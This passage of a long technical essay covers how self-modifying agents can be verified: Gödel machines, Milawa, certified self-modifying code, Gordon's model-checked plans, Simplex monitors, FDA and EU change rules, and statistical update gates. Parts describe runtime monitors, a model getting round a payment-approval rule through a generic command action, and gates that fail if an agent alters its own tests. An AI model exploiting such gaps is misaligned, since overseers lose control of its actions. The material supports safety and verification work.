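The proof searcher then tries "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs. A proof technique can add to a proof only by calling a few fixed instructions, such as one that appends an axiom and one that applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems. It can therefore waste time but can't write an invalid proof. Another instruction lets proofs use observations by reading part of the storage and recording, as a theorem, the bits it finds there at that moment. Schmidhuber remarks that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

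The searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to a probability P(w) that the programmer assigns to each technique w. Longer techniques get lower probabilities. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique with P(w) ≥ 2⁻ⁱ for at most 2ⁱP(w) steps. If w would need f steps to produce the required proof, the whole search takes at most a constant times f/P(w) steps. Theorists call this optimal because 1/P(w) doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, but 1/P(w) can be enormous. If the language has 10 equally probable instructions and w is 50 instructions long, 1/P(w) is 10⁵⁰.

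A proof technique can also write a candidate program, `switchprog`. The searcher is looking for a "target theorem", which compares two futures from a moment t₁ shortly ahead:

u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)) > u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)).

The machine runs `switchprog` if the switchbit is set to 1; otherwise it carries on as before, including the search for other candidates. Once the searcher has proved the theorem, a short routine confirms that there is still time before t₁, sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to `switchprog`. That program can then rewrite all the software, including the axioms and the proof searcher. It can also replace the utility function, but only if the machine has proved that this is worthwhile according to the old one.

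Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every such switch is "globally optimal", by which he means that its utility is higher than that of waiting for the searcher to produce another candidate. The proof is that the utility of waiting already takes into account every candidate the searcher might find later, so a program that beats waiting is a better choice than holding out for any of them. Utility also includes all the reward up to time T, so if a change would lead to a ruinous one later, its utility is low and the machine can't prove that it is useful.

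The theorem assumes that someone can write the utility as a formula and that the axioms are consistent. Applying it to a real machine also requires the axioms to be true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. For example, axioms that describe a sloping floor as level can be consistent, and a robot might prove from them that a new way of walking will help when it will actually make the robot fall. Schmidhuber adds that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine would prove only that statements hold with some probability.

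The theorem also uses "globally optimal" in a narrower sense than the phrase suggests. It compares switching now with what this particular searcher would otherwise do. If a much better program exists but the searcher would need 10⁵⁰ steps to find it, switching to a mediocre one now can be optimal in Schmidhuber's sense. He accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. Moser and colleagues show that, in general, any gate that never accepts a non-improvement must reject some real improvements.

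Some changes are easy to justify. The machine can prove that it should double the speed of one of its subroutines by showing that the change will save more time than it takes, without calculating either utility.

### Attempts to build one

In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) considered how to build such a machine. Two years later Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described the state of the work in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He had written Sleight, a system that compiles Scheme programs and runs them on a virtual machine whose internal state the programs can inspect and change. Like the design that Jonquet and Cerri borrowed, Sleight draws on research about towers of interpreters, in which each interpreter runs on another that programs can also reach. Steunebrink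 objected that an endless tower leaves the meaning of a program without a foundation. Sleight imitates the tower on a fixed base, using a single interpreter with a stack of saved states.

Steunebrink regarded the problem of letting a program inspect and modify itself at any moment as solved. On an average desktop computer, Sleight gave a program about 50 million opportunities a second to do so. But he was still encoding Sleight's rules of operation in a program that ran on Sleight, so that the machine could reason about itself. He thought Löb's theorem, which restricts what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs, might be an obstacle. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about a running program that contains the prover. Although he was trying to build a Gödel machine, he did not rely on proof alone. He was also working on a different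 kind of AI system, which people would raise by interacting with it, testing it occasionally as schools test children, and correcting it.

Nobody appears to have completed a Gödel machine that proved that a change to itself would be useful and then made it. Recent systems named after it do not require such a proof. In *Gödel Agent*, a language model makes the changes, guided by objectives in its prompts. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* scores new versions on tasks. Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) call their *Huxley-Gödel Machine* an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine.

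Schmidhuber's paper answered the objection that computers could not prove non-trivial theorems without human help. That objection is now much weaker. *Goedel-Code-Prover*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, presents a system that searches automatically for proofs that code meets its specification on every possible input. The proofs are written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, reports that AI helped verify the borrow checker of the programming language Move, a component that checks how programs use references to data. It estimates that the work would have taken five to six months without AI. The organisation is also part of a public project to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its implementation. In all this work, however, people can state exactly what the program is supposed to do.

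### Milawa, which replaces its own proof checker

The theorem prover Milawa has verified changes to itself on a smaller scale. It replaces its own proof checker ten times, each time first proving that the replacement is trustworthy.

Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. Davis (2009) began his defence talk, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, with the question "Can we establish, in advance, that a useful theorem prover is sound?" A sound prover accepts only theorems. A simple proof checker is easy to trust, but it needs proofs written in tiny steps, which can become too long to store. A more powerful checker accepts shorter proofs but is more complicated and more likely to contain mistakes.

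Milawa starts with a simple checker called `logic.proofp`. A command named `switch` tells the program to use another checker, N, from then on. The program obeys only if its current checker has already accepted a proof of what Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, call the fidelity claim. Roughly, this is that for every x,

if N accepts x as a proof, then some proof p has the same conclusion as x, and `logic.proofp` accepts p.

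For example, the second checker can go from "A or B" to "B or A" in one step. The original checker has no such rule, but it can reach the same conclusion in three lines:

1. A or B (given)
2. not-A or A (a basic rule)
3. B or A (from lines 1 and 2, by the rule that "A or B" and "not-A or C" together give "B or C")

A short program can write out these lines for any A and B. Davis proved that the original checker always accepts the result, so any proof that uses the new rule can be rewritten as a longer proof without it. The second checker has 26 new rules, and the proof of its fidelity takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Each later checker adds more powerful methods, and the eleventh can carry out a sequence of Milawa's proof-finding methods as a single step.

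Davis and Myreen compared the checkers on a single theorem about Milawa's evaluator. They couldn't construct the proof for the original checker, as the attempt failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The second checker took almost nine hours to check its version of the proof, and the eleventh took under three minutes.

Every fidelity claim refers to the original checker rather than the one being replaced, so the standard stays the same over a series of replacements. But the claim is only a safety property. Davis and Myreen point out that it would be safe to install a checker that accepts no proofs. Milawa doesn't require a replacement to be an improvement. Davis chose the new methods himself, using tools that showed what made the proofs long. The Gödel machine's target theorem is harder to prove because it has to establish that the change is useful.

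The fidelity claim must also carry over from the function it describes, which is defined in Milawa's logic, to the Lisp program that checks the later proofs. Unlike the STROBE student, Milawa has protection against a mismatch between the two. Its kernel, the small program that contains the original checker and processes commands, produces the Lisp version of each definition itself and doesn't let users redefine the kernel's own functions.

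The chain of proofs begins with a checker that Milawa did not verify. According to the project's web page, Kookamara's *Milawa*, it is short enough for people to verify through the "social process" of mathematics. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used a separate theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows this logic, and that a Lisp system written for the purpose runs the kernel correctly, down to its 8,200 machine instructions. Their final theorem is that every statement Milawa accepts as proved is true, although Milawa may stop with an error message. The theorem assumes that the processor matches their model and that some unverified code for input and output works.

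The exercise uncovered two minor bugs in the kernel, which many careful people had read. Davis and Myreen saw no way to use either bug to prove something false.

### Machine code that overwrites itself

Milawa's Lisp system adds new machine code after the existing code. A program that overwrites its own instructions is harder to reason about, because the usual methods of proving programs correct assume that code in memory stays fixed. Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007), in *Certified self-modifying code*, developed a logic without this assumption. It treats instructions as data, so a proof tracks them like any other values in memory.

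An invented program with three instructions illustrates the idea. Let r be a number that the program stores outside these three addresses:

| Address | Instruction at the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | Write "add 2 to r" into address 2 |
| 2 | Add 1 to r |
| 3 | Stop |

Someone who took the code to be fixed would conclude that r increases by 1. In fact, the program replaces its second instruction before reaching it, so r increases by 2. A proof that treats code as data describes the contents of address 2 at every stage:

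- Before the first step, r = n and address 2 holds "add 1 to r".
- After the first step, r = n and address 2 holds "add 2 to r".
- After the second step, r = n + 2.

Now suppose the first instruction writes whatever instruction arrives as input. Nobody can say in advance what r will be, but if every possible input is an instruction to add a positive number to r, one can still prove that r will increase. If the input can be any instruction, nothing useful can be proved about r.

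Other researchers have applied similar reasoning to more realistic programs. Myreen, in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, verified a compiler that generates machine code while the program runs. His processor model includes the instruction cache, a fast memory that may still hold old instructions after a program overwrites the originals. *Smocq Formal Verification of Self Modifying Code* (2026) describes a tool for machine-checked proofs about real self-modifying code, including code that changes only part of an instruction. It gives a detailed proof for a toy program, but only a sketch for a realistic hot patcher, which repairs software while that software is running. Such proofs evidently still take a lot of work.

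### What a conversation leaves out

Such proofs are possible for Milawa and the verified compiler because the logic and the rules of the underlying machine stay fixed, the specification is exact, and every change is code whose effects follow from those rules.

Their changes also preserve what the system is supposed to do. Milawa's eleventh checker can prove only what the first could prove with unlimited memory, and a just-in-time compiler is meant to run a program faster without changing its results. This makes the specification much easier to write, because the old version largely provides it.

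In a conversation, however, the teacher often wants to give the student an ability it lacks, such as broadcasting, so the student's old evaluator can't serve as the specification. Somebody has to write one, and in the ticket dialogue the customer never finished doing so. Otherwise the STROBE agents are well suited to this method, since Scheme's rules are fixed and the lessons arrive as code. Given an exact specification of a broadcast, the teacher could send proofs that the new procedure meets it and that the old message types still work.

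One can apply the method to parts of a language-model agent's harness, for example by proving that a rewritten control loop still requires permission before every payment. It is much harder to prove what the model will do after someone adds a sentence to its prompt, because a useful proof would have to cover a large class of prompts without running the model on each one.

### Can the axioms include probabilities?

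The main objection to requiring proofs is that useful changes to learned systems can rarely be proved beneficial in advance. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give the example of an automated training process that proposes a lower learning rate, so that training adjusts the weights in smaller steps. The process trains a version of the model with this setting and measures higher accuracy. This is some evidence for adopting the new version, but it does not prove that the version will do better in future.

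Schmidhuber replies that a proof can be about probabilities. He defines utility as an expected value and allows the axioms to describe an uncertain environment. He also notes that machine learning researchers have proved many theorems about methods that deal with random data. Wu and colleagues, who replace the proofs with statistical tests, agree that formal reasoning is compatible with uncertainty. They say the difficulty is obtaining a suitable model of a complex learning system, and then the proof.

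A simple case illustrates the reply. Suppose the incumbent has answered 60 of 100 test questions correctly and the candidate has answered 90. The machine can record both results as theorems because it has observed them. Suppose also that, according to the axioms, each version has a fixed but unknown probability of answering any question correctly, all values of this probability were equally likely beforehand, and the answers are independent. After k correct answers out of n, the probability that the next answer is correct is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 61/102 (about 0.60) for the incumbent and 91/102 (about 0.89) for the candidate. If each correct answer earns the same reward, and switching doesn't itself reduce the reward or interfere with later searches, the machine can prove that it should switch.

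The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on the axioms, which imply that future questions will be like the first hundred. The test results can't establish this. If users start asking a different kind of question, the candidate may do worse than the incumbent.

A cautious programmer could add more possible environments to the set M. But if the machine must prove that a change helps in all of them, a large enough M will include one in which the questions change tomorrow and the unmodified machine does better. Making the axioms safer in this way means the machine can prove fewer changes useful. The programmer could instead assign a probability to each environment. One of Schmidhuber's examples uses the Speed Prior, which gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. The machine can then weigh the environments by probability, but its conclusion depends on the probabilities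 the programmer chose.

The target theorem also compares all the reward until time T, not just the reward for the next answer, including the effects of the change on every later change. To prove the theorem for the lower learning rate, the machine would need to model both the data and how the training process will continue to search for improvements.

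## The view that the permitted changes can be limited and checked beforehand

Proving each change separately is a lot of work if an agent changes often. An easier approach is to allow the agent only a few kinds of change, and to prove once, for each kind, that it can't destroy some required property. If the first version has the property, every later version does, so here too nobody has to predict what the agent will become.

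The aim is to choose the set U of possible changes so that, for every agent A that meets S and every u in U, u(A) also meets S. The obedient STROBE student's U was far too large for this. If a student may add message types but not alter the old ones or anything they rely on, a single proof that the old types still work covers every permitted lesson, including lessons nobody has thought of yet.

### Two rovers and a lander

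Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory worked out this approach for much simpler agents in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000). The title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. Gordon considers the law too general to implement and wants designers to translate it into properties a program can check, such as "Never delete a user's file".

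Each of her agents follows a plan in the form of a finite-state automaton, which is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. At every time step, the agent picks one of the actions its current state allows, observes what the other agents did, and moves to the state the plan prescribes for that combination of actions. The plan doesn't determine which allowed action the agent picks, so it describes a set of possible action sequences.

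Gordon's example is a planetary mission. Rover F collects samples far from the lander and delivers them to rover I, which takes them to the lander, L. The lander can receive samples, transmit data to Earth or pause. The designer has two requirements:

- P1: I never delivers while L is transmitting.
- P2: whenever F delivers, L eventually receives.

P1 is an Invariance property, which requires that some action or combination of actions p never occurs. P2 is a Response property, which requires that every trigger p is eventually followed by a response q. Logicians write these as □¬p and □(p → ◇q), where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually".

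Although each plan has only two or three states, Gordon remarks that most readers couldn't tell by looking at them whether P1 and P2 hold. A program called a model checker can check this. It combines the plans into a joint plan, whose states are triples such as (collecting, receiving, transmitting), and searches everything the agents can do from the start. It either confirms a property or produces a counterexample, and here it confirmed both properties. The search always ends because there are finitely many joint states, but their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 joint states, and ten such agents have about 3 × 10¹⁶.

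The agents start work only after their plans have passed this check. They then adapt the plans one small change at a time. For example, if the lander's transmitter is damaged, the lander may delete the action "transmit" from its plan. After any change that might break a property, one of the agents runs the check again. If the new plan fails, the learner can try a different change or repair the plan, though Gordon leaves methods of repair to future work. Her main question is which changes don't need another check.

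### Changes that need no second check

Deletions are the simplest case. Let Seq(M) be the set of all infinite action sequences that a plan M allows. M has a property if every sequence in Seq(M) has it. Deleting a transition between two states, or some of the actions that trigger it, can remove sequences but can't create any. If M′ is the new plan, then Seq(M′) ⊆ Seq(M), so M′ has every property that M has. The lander can therefore delete "transmit" without anyone checking P1 or P2 again.

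Gordon argues that a Response property still holds if the learner deletes a step between the trigger and the response, because the sequences containing that step disappear. This relies on her assumption that the learner always leaves the agent with a next step. If a plan could get stuck after the trigger, no infinite sequence would pass through that point, so the proof would not account for the missing response.

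Adding a transition, or more actions that trigger an existing one, can create new sequences, so it carries no such guarantee.

The learner can also redirect an action so that taking it in a given state leads somewhere new. If it now leads back to that state, or to one the agent could already move to directly from there, no new actions become reachable. Every Invariance property therefore still holds, but a Response property may fail. Gordon gives a small plan in which every action a is eventually followed by an action d. Action b takes the agent to state 2, and a takes it on to state 3. The learner then redirects a so that the agent stays in state 2. The plan now allows the sequence b, a, a, a, …, which never contains d.

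| Change to a single plan | Invariance properties | Response properties |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition, or some of the actions that trigger it | Safe | Safe |
| Redirect an action to the same state, or to one already a single step away | Safe | Check again |
| Redirect an action to any other state | Check again | Check again |
| Add a transition, or more actions that trigger one | Check again | Check again |

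When several agents each change their own plans, only the deletions remain safe. In the rover example's original plans, if the lander transmits while rover I is receiving samples, the lander moves to its receiving state. Suppose the lander changes this step so that it stays in its transmitting state. This adds no new actions to the lander's own plan. But the agents can now reach a joint state in which rover I has to deliver and the lander may transmit, which violates P1, even though rover I's plan hasn't changed.

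This is a problem for a society like the one Jonquet and Cerri imagined. Its agents mostly gain abilities, so few of their changes would be deletions. Because the agents learn separately, nobody would have the joint plan needed to check the other changes.

### Checking only the altered part

For the remaining changes, Gordon shortens the second check. If the learner redirects one action in one state, everything before the agents reach that state stays the same. The new check therefore starts from the joint states that the previous check reached and that include the altered state. It follows the altered action, then searches everything that can come after it.

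The check is even shorter when a single plan gains another action on an existing transition. The agent can reach the same states as before, so for an Invariance property, the program only has to check whether the property forbids the new action. For a Response property, the program rejects the new action if it is a trigger. If the old actions on that transition were all responses, the new one must be a response too, because an earlier trigger might have depended on them. This test never passes a change that breaks the property, but it rejects some changes that would have kept it.

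Gordon timed these methods on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation, using three randomly generated plans, five properties of each type and six runs per property. With 45 states in each plan, the average times were:

| Change | Property | Full check | Shorter check | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect one action | Invariance | 0.40 s | 0.0018 s | 230 times |
| Redirect one action | Response | 0.77 s | 0.093 s | 8 times |
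| Add an action to a transition | Invariance | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | 100,000 times |
| Add an action to a transition | Response | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | 480 million times |

The last figure, Gordon's reported speedup of "½-billion-fold", compares the quick test for Response properties with checking the whole altered plan from scratch, which took about 48 minutes.

The comparison makes the quick test look better than it is. Half of its verdicts on these plans were false alarms, as were a third of those on plans with 25 states. The full check also did more work, because it listed every violation, over 12,500 per run on average, and each one required a further search. This extra work probably took up much of the 48 minutes. When Gordon redirected actions instead, none of the changes happened to break a property, and the full check took less than a second. She also tried a more general shortened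 check on the 48-minute problems, which raised no false alarms but still took 40 minutes.

Gordon argues, in reply to the worry about false alarms, that an agent could run the quick test on a long series of changes until one passed, in far less time than a single full check would take. This is reasonable if the agent has many acceptable changes to choose from, but less helpful if a teacher wants the agent to learn one particular thing and the test wrongly rejects it.

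### Handing control to a simpler controller

A model checker needs a plan it can search. It often can't search a controller that contains a neural network, so engineers limit what the controller can do while it runs, whatever it has learned.

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, a primary controller that is not fully verified normally runs the system. If a monitor detects that the system is about to violate a safety limit, a switch gives control to a simpler, verified backup controller.

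The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to succeed. Suppose a rover has a top speed of 2 metres per second and brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs at most 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If the monitor measures the distance to the nearest cliff edge every half-second, the rover can travel at most 1 metre between measurements. A monitor that brakes whenever the edge is within 3 metres will therefore always stop the rover in time, provided the rover starts more than 3 metres from the edge.

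The calculation uses only the top speed, the brakes and the timing of the monitor, so the primary controller can change in any way without affecting the result. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) use this in *Neural Simplex Architecture* to retrain a neural controller while the system is operating, drawing on the occasions when it produced a potentially unsafe command. They later let it take over again from the backup, whereas in the traditional design the backup stays in control once it has taken over. They tried the method on a ground rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas.

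Even the backup need not be verified beforehand. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that verification with checks during operation. Such a system keeps the last safe course of action it computed and can fall back on it at any time. They prove that the architecture is safe and use it to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s whose neural controllers occasionally output unsafe commands.

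According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), such a design is meant to limit the learning controller's authority, not to make the controller fully verifiable. *GURU* extends the idea to a hierarchy of learned agents, where a rules engine determines when a validated algorithm should take over from them.

An engineer could put a similar monitor between the STROBE student and the network to block any message to an agent outside an approved list. As long as no message could alter the monitor, this limit would hold however the student's interpreter changed. The fallback is easier here than for an aircraft, which has to keep flying, because sending nothing is usually harmless.

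Monitors have two weaknesses compared with checking the plan beforehand. Gordon points out that a monitor can block a forbidden action but can't ensure that the plan is still good without it. A monitor also can't catch a violation of a Response property such as P2, because however long the lander has gone without receiving anything, it might still receive something later. A deadline would solve this, but Gordon's method doesn't handle deadlines.

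### Declaring changes to a regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a version of this idea to medical devices that use AI and change after they go on sale. A company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original marketing application for a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) notes that such plans may particularly suit devices designed to change over time.

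Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* reports that a plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) marks these recommendations as non-binding on its title page. The agency issued another final version in August 2025, which appears to be the current one. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) says that this version also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

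In effect, the FDA approves a range of possible updates, and the test each must pass, before any of them exist. This guarantee is weaker than Gordon's because she proves that every deletion keeps the property, while a device maker only promises to validate each new version in an agreed way. The result depends on how good the validation is, and a device can still get gradually worse through a series of updates that were each acceptable.

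The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. A provider must have such a system assessed before putting it on the market, and again after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn, or to its performance, doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, the first assessment must also have covered the change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment.

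At the end of 2026, this exception is law, but the duties it modifies don't yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 43 by replacing its third paragraph, but left the fourth unchanged. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The Data Protection Report (2026) says the duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The delay gives a standards committee time to publish standards that providers can follow. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidance on what counts as a substantial modification.

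CERRE's analysis shows that there are many questions for that guidance to settle. In one of its examples, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system with a newer one. Whether this requires a new assessment depends on which changes the first assessment covered in advance, so providers have a reason to define the first assessment's scope broadly. CERRE also suggests that the guidance should address added tools, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts, which are all parts of the harness.

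CERRE describes a similar problem to the rovers' in a hospital. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another, on the ward, uses this estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first system's provider recalibrates it on more recent patients, as its declared plan allows, and the estimates for elderly patients improve. But the estimates no longer mean quite what they did when the ward system's provider validated it, so the ward system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

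A more basic problem is that a general-purpose agent may never have had an initial assessment to compare a change against. Even with one, an agent as open to change as the STROBE student would gain little from Article 43(4), because its provider couldn't say in advance what its partners would teach it.

### What the limits cost

Gordon's agents are far less capable than an agent with a rewritable interpreter. For example, a plan with 45 states can't count more than 44 samples exactly, whereas a Scheme program can count for as long as it has memory. This limit makes the model checker's search finite. Edmonds and Bryson's proof that no general checker exists doesn't apply to plans of a fixed finite size, though a search can still be too long to carry out. Gordon's method also excludes plans that involve probabilities, and she doesn't settle how best to check several changes made at once.

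Still, a finite plan can govern part of a more powerful agent. Gordon's properties hold however the agent chooses among its allowed actions, so a language model could make the choice. Suppose the harness has a finite set of states and allows the action "pay" only after a person has approved the payment. A model checker can verify this rule without examining the model's weights. But the harness must confine the model to the listed actions, and the list must distinguish the actions that matter. If the list includes "run any command", the model may be able to make a payment without using the action "pay".

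The larger problem is that the proof doesn't show that the lander is still competent. When the lander deletes "transmit", P1 and P2 still hold, and nothing is lost if the transmitter is damaged. But the proof would be just as valid if the transmitter worked perfectly, and the lander would then never send any data to Earth. Gordon recognises that a learner must check that it hasn't produced a useless plan, but by "useless" she means that the plan allows no action sequences at all, so this lander would pass the check.

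This is because P1 and P2 are claims about every sequence the plan allows, while the ability to transmit requires only that some allowed sequence includes transmitting. Deleting sequences therefore can't make P1 or P2 false, but it can remove abilities. If sequences are added instead, the old ones remain and so do the abilities, but the new ones may break a rule. When the teacher adds a branch for broadcasts and leaves the old evaluator intact, the student can still do what it could before, but someone has to check what else it can now do.

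## The view that each change can be certified statistically

The owner of a language-model agent usually wants to know whether a rewritten prompt or a new tool makes the agent better at its work. Neither the text of the change nor a list of permitted changes can show this, but the owner can test it by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and comparing their scores. On the statistical view, this comparison can replace a proof if it is made before the change takes effect and the total chance of error over all changes stays below a fixed limit, such as 5 per cent.

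Edmonds and Bryson's published test results stop applying when the code changes. On this view, each new version must pass its own test. Passing gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, because the guarantee concerns average performance and has a small chance of being wrong.

### Bio-creep

Medical statisticians studied this problem before AI researchers did. Suppose a regulator approves any new drug that is at most slightly worse than the current one, then compares the next drug with the newly approved one. After several approvals, the latest drug may be much worse than the first, even though every drug passed. Statisticians call this "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether software updates could cause the same decline under the kind of declared change plan that the FDA was then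 proposing.

A program that detects a disease can be scored on sensitivity, the share of sick people it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update is acceptable if neither score falls by more than a margin, here 0.05, and at least one rises. If both scores start at 0.79, the first update might lower sensitivity by 0.025 and raise specificity by 0.0125, and the second might raise sensitivity by 0.0125 and lower specificity by 0.025. Both updates are acceptable, but together they reduce each score to 0.7775, so the program is worse on both scores than the version the regulator first approved.

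Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer that kept proposing updates of this kind over 200 time steps. A policy that compared each update only with the version in use approved about nine updates per run, and both scores fell from about 0.79 to 0.72. A policy that compared each update with every version approved so far approved about one per run, and the scores stayed at about 0.78. In another simulation, proposals improved for a while and then alternately worsened and recovered. There, a policy that compared updates only with the original version let the manufacturer lose earlier gains and finished at 0.75, while the stricter policies finished at 0.80.

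Errors can also build up through chance alone. If a test wrongly passes a useless update 5 per cent of the time, and a manufacturer submits 40 useless updates, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent, if the tests are independent. One remedy is to set a single error allowance for the whole series and have each test use up part of it. But later updates then face increasingly strict tests, until hardly any can pass. Statisticians call this "alpha-death", after the usual symbol for a test's permitted error rate. Feng and colleagues avoided it by limiting errors only within a moving window of 15 time steps. They doubted that an automatic policy could control errors indefinitely without giving up much improvement, and suggested that human experts might do a full review every couple of years.

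### One error budget for every change

The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025 and revised in September 2026, replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test for each change. An agent's score is its average on a declared distribution of tasks, and a candidate must beat the current agent's score to replace it. The test allows no margin for slightly worse versions, so the score can decline only if a test result is wrong. Wu and colleagues limit the risk of such errors over the agent's lifetime.

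The owner chooses δ, the permitted chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. The procedure for each attempt is then as follows:

1. The proposer generates candidates and may try them out on development tasks, in any way it likes.
2. The gate picks one candidate and freezes it, together with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It reserves a share αₖ of the error budget for this attempt, the kth, and records this before it sees any results.
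4. It runs both versions on the same fresh tasks. If the evidence is strong enough, it installs the candidate. Otherwise it keeps the incumbent.
5. It records the outcome. The share is spent even if the candidate failed or the test was interrupted, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

One way to divide the budget is αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. The shares never add up to more than δ, because 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so consecutive terms partly cancel in the sum.

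The main theorem is that the chance of ever accepting a non-improvement is at most δ, however many attempts there are. The proof is short. Let Fₖ be the event that the kth candidate is no improvement and the gate accepts it anyway. The test guarantees that, whatever happened earlier, Fₖ has a probability of at most αₖ. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their chances, so

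P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃ or …) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

The attempts need not be independent. The proposer can use every earlier result, and the kinds of change it suggests can depend on what the gate has accepted. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change is a real improvement and the agent's true average score never falls.

This reply to Jonquet and Cerri is much like the induction over proofs, but with a 5 per cent chance of failure. It holds only if the scoring rule and the tasks stay the same and the agent can't alter the tests or the record of the budget. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will improve.

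### Betting against the candidate

The gate needs a test with a guaranteed error rate. In an ordinary test, the experimenter fixes the number of trials beforehand and looks at the result once. Someone who looks after every trial and stops as soon as the result is favourable has many more chances to mistake luck for improvement. This matters for an automatic gate because trials cost money, which is a reason to stop early.

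A test based on betting solves the problem. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a simple form of it for language-model agents. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same tasks, and the test ignores every task on which both succeed or both fail. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it has at most a 50% chance of being the one that succeeded on each remaining task.

The test can be explained as a series of bets by a gambler who starts with £1 and bets half of his money on the candidate each time. A win multiplies his money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the bets are fair, he has £1 on average however long he plays. The gate accepts the candidate once he has at least £1/α, which is £20 for an error rate of 5 per cent. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

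He can look at his money as often as he likes because, when the candidate is no better, the probability p that he ever reaches £1/α is at most α. Suppose he stops playing if he gets there. His average wealth is then at least p × £1/α, because he can never have less than nothing. But nobody can make an average profit from fair or unfavourable bets by choosing when to stop, so his average wealth is at most the £1 he started with. Therefore p ≤ α.

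The shrinking budget raises the gambler's target. With δ = 0.05, he needs £40 at the first attempt, which takes ten straight wins, and £2,200 at the tenth, which takes 19.

The size of the bets affects how often real improvements pass, but not the error rate. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, where each trial gave a result of +1 or −1, a gambler who always bet a fifth of his money tended to lose it in the long run unless the true average gain was above about 0.10, because he was betting too much for a smaller advantage. They also describe a test that splits the initial pound among several gamblers with different bet sizes and adds up their winnings. This test is equally safe, but it isn't always better at detecting small gains.

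### How many trials a certificate takes

Wu and colleagues give a formula for the number of trials that is enough for a simpler test with a fixed sample. Let μ be the candidate's true gain in average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β the chance of missing it. The test detects the gain with a probability of at least 1 − β if the number of paired trials n satisfies

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

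Take a gain of 0.05, such as a rise from 60 to 65 per cent of tasks solved, with a total error of 0.05 and an 80 per cent chance of detection, so that β = 0.2. At the first attempt, α₁ = 0.025. The two square roots are then 1.921 and 1.269, their sum squared is 10.17, and 2/μ² is 800, which makes about 8,100 pairs. Later attempts need more:

| Attempt | Share of the error budget | Pairs for a gain of 0.05 | Pairs for a gain of 0.01 |
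|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 8,100 | 203,000 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 9,600 | 239,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 13,100 | 327,000 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 18,200 | 454,000 |

The number of trials needed to certify a change grows only logarithmically with the number of attempts, but it grows with the inverse square of the size of the gain. Once an agent has made its big improvements and its typical gain shrinks to a fifth of what it was, it needs 25 times as many trials.

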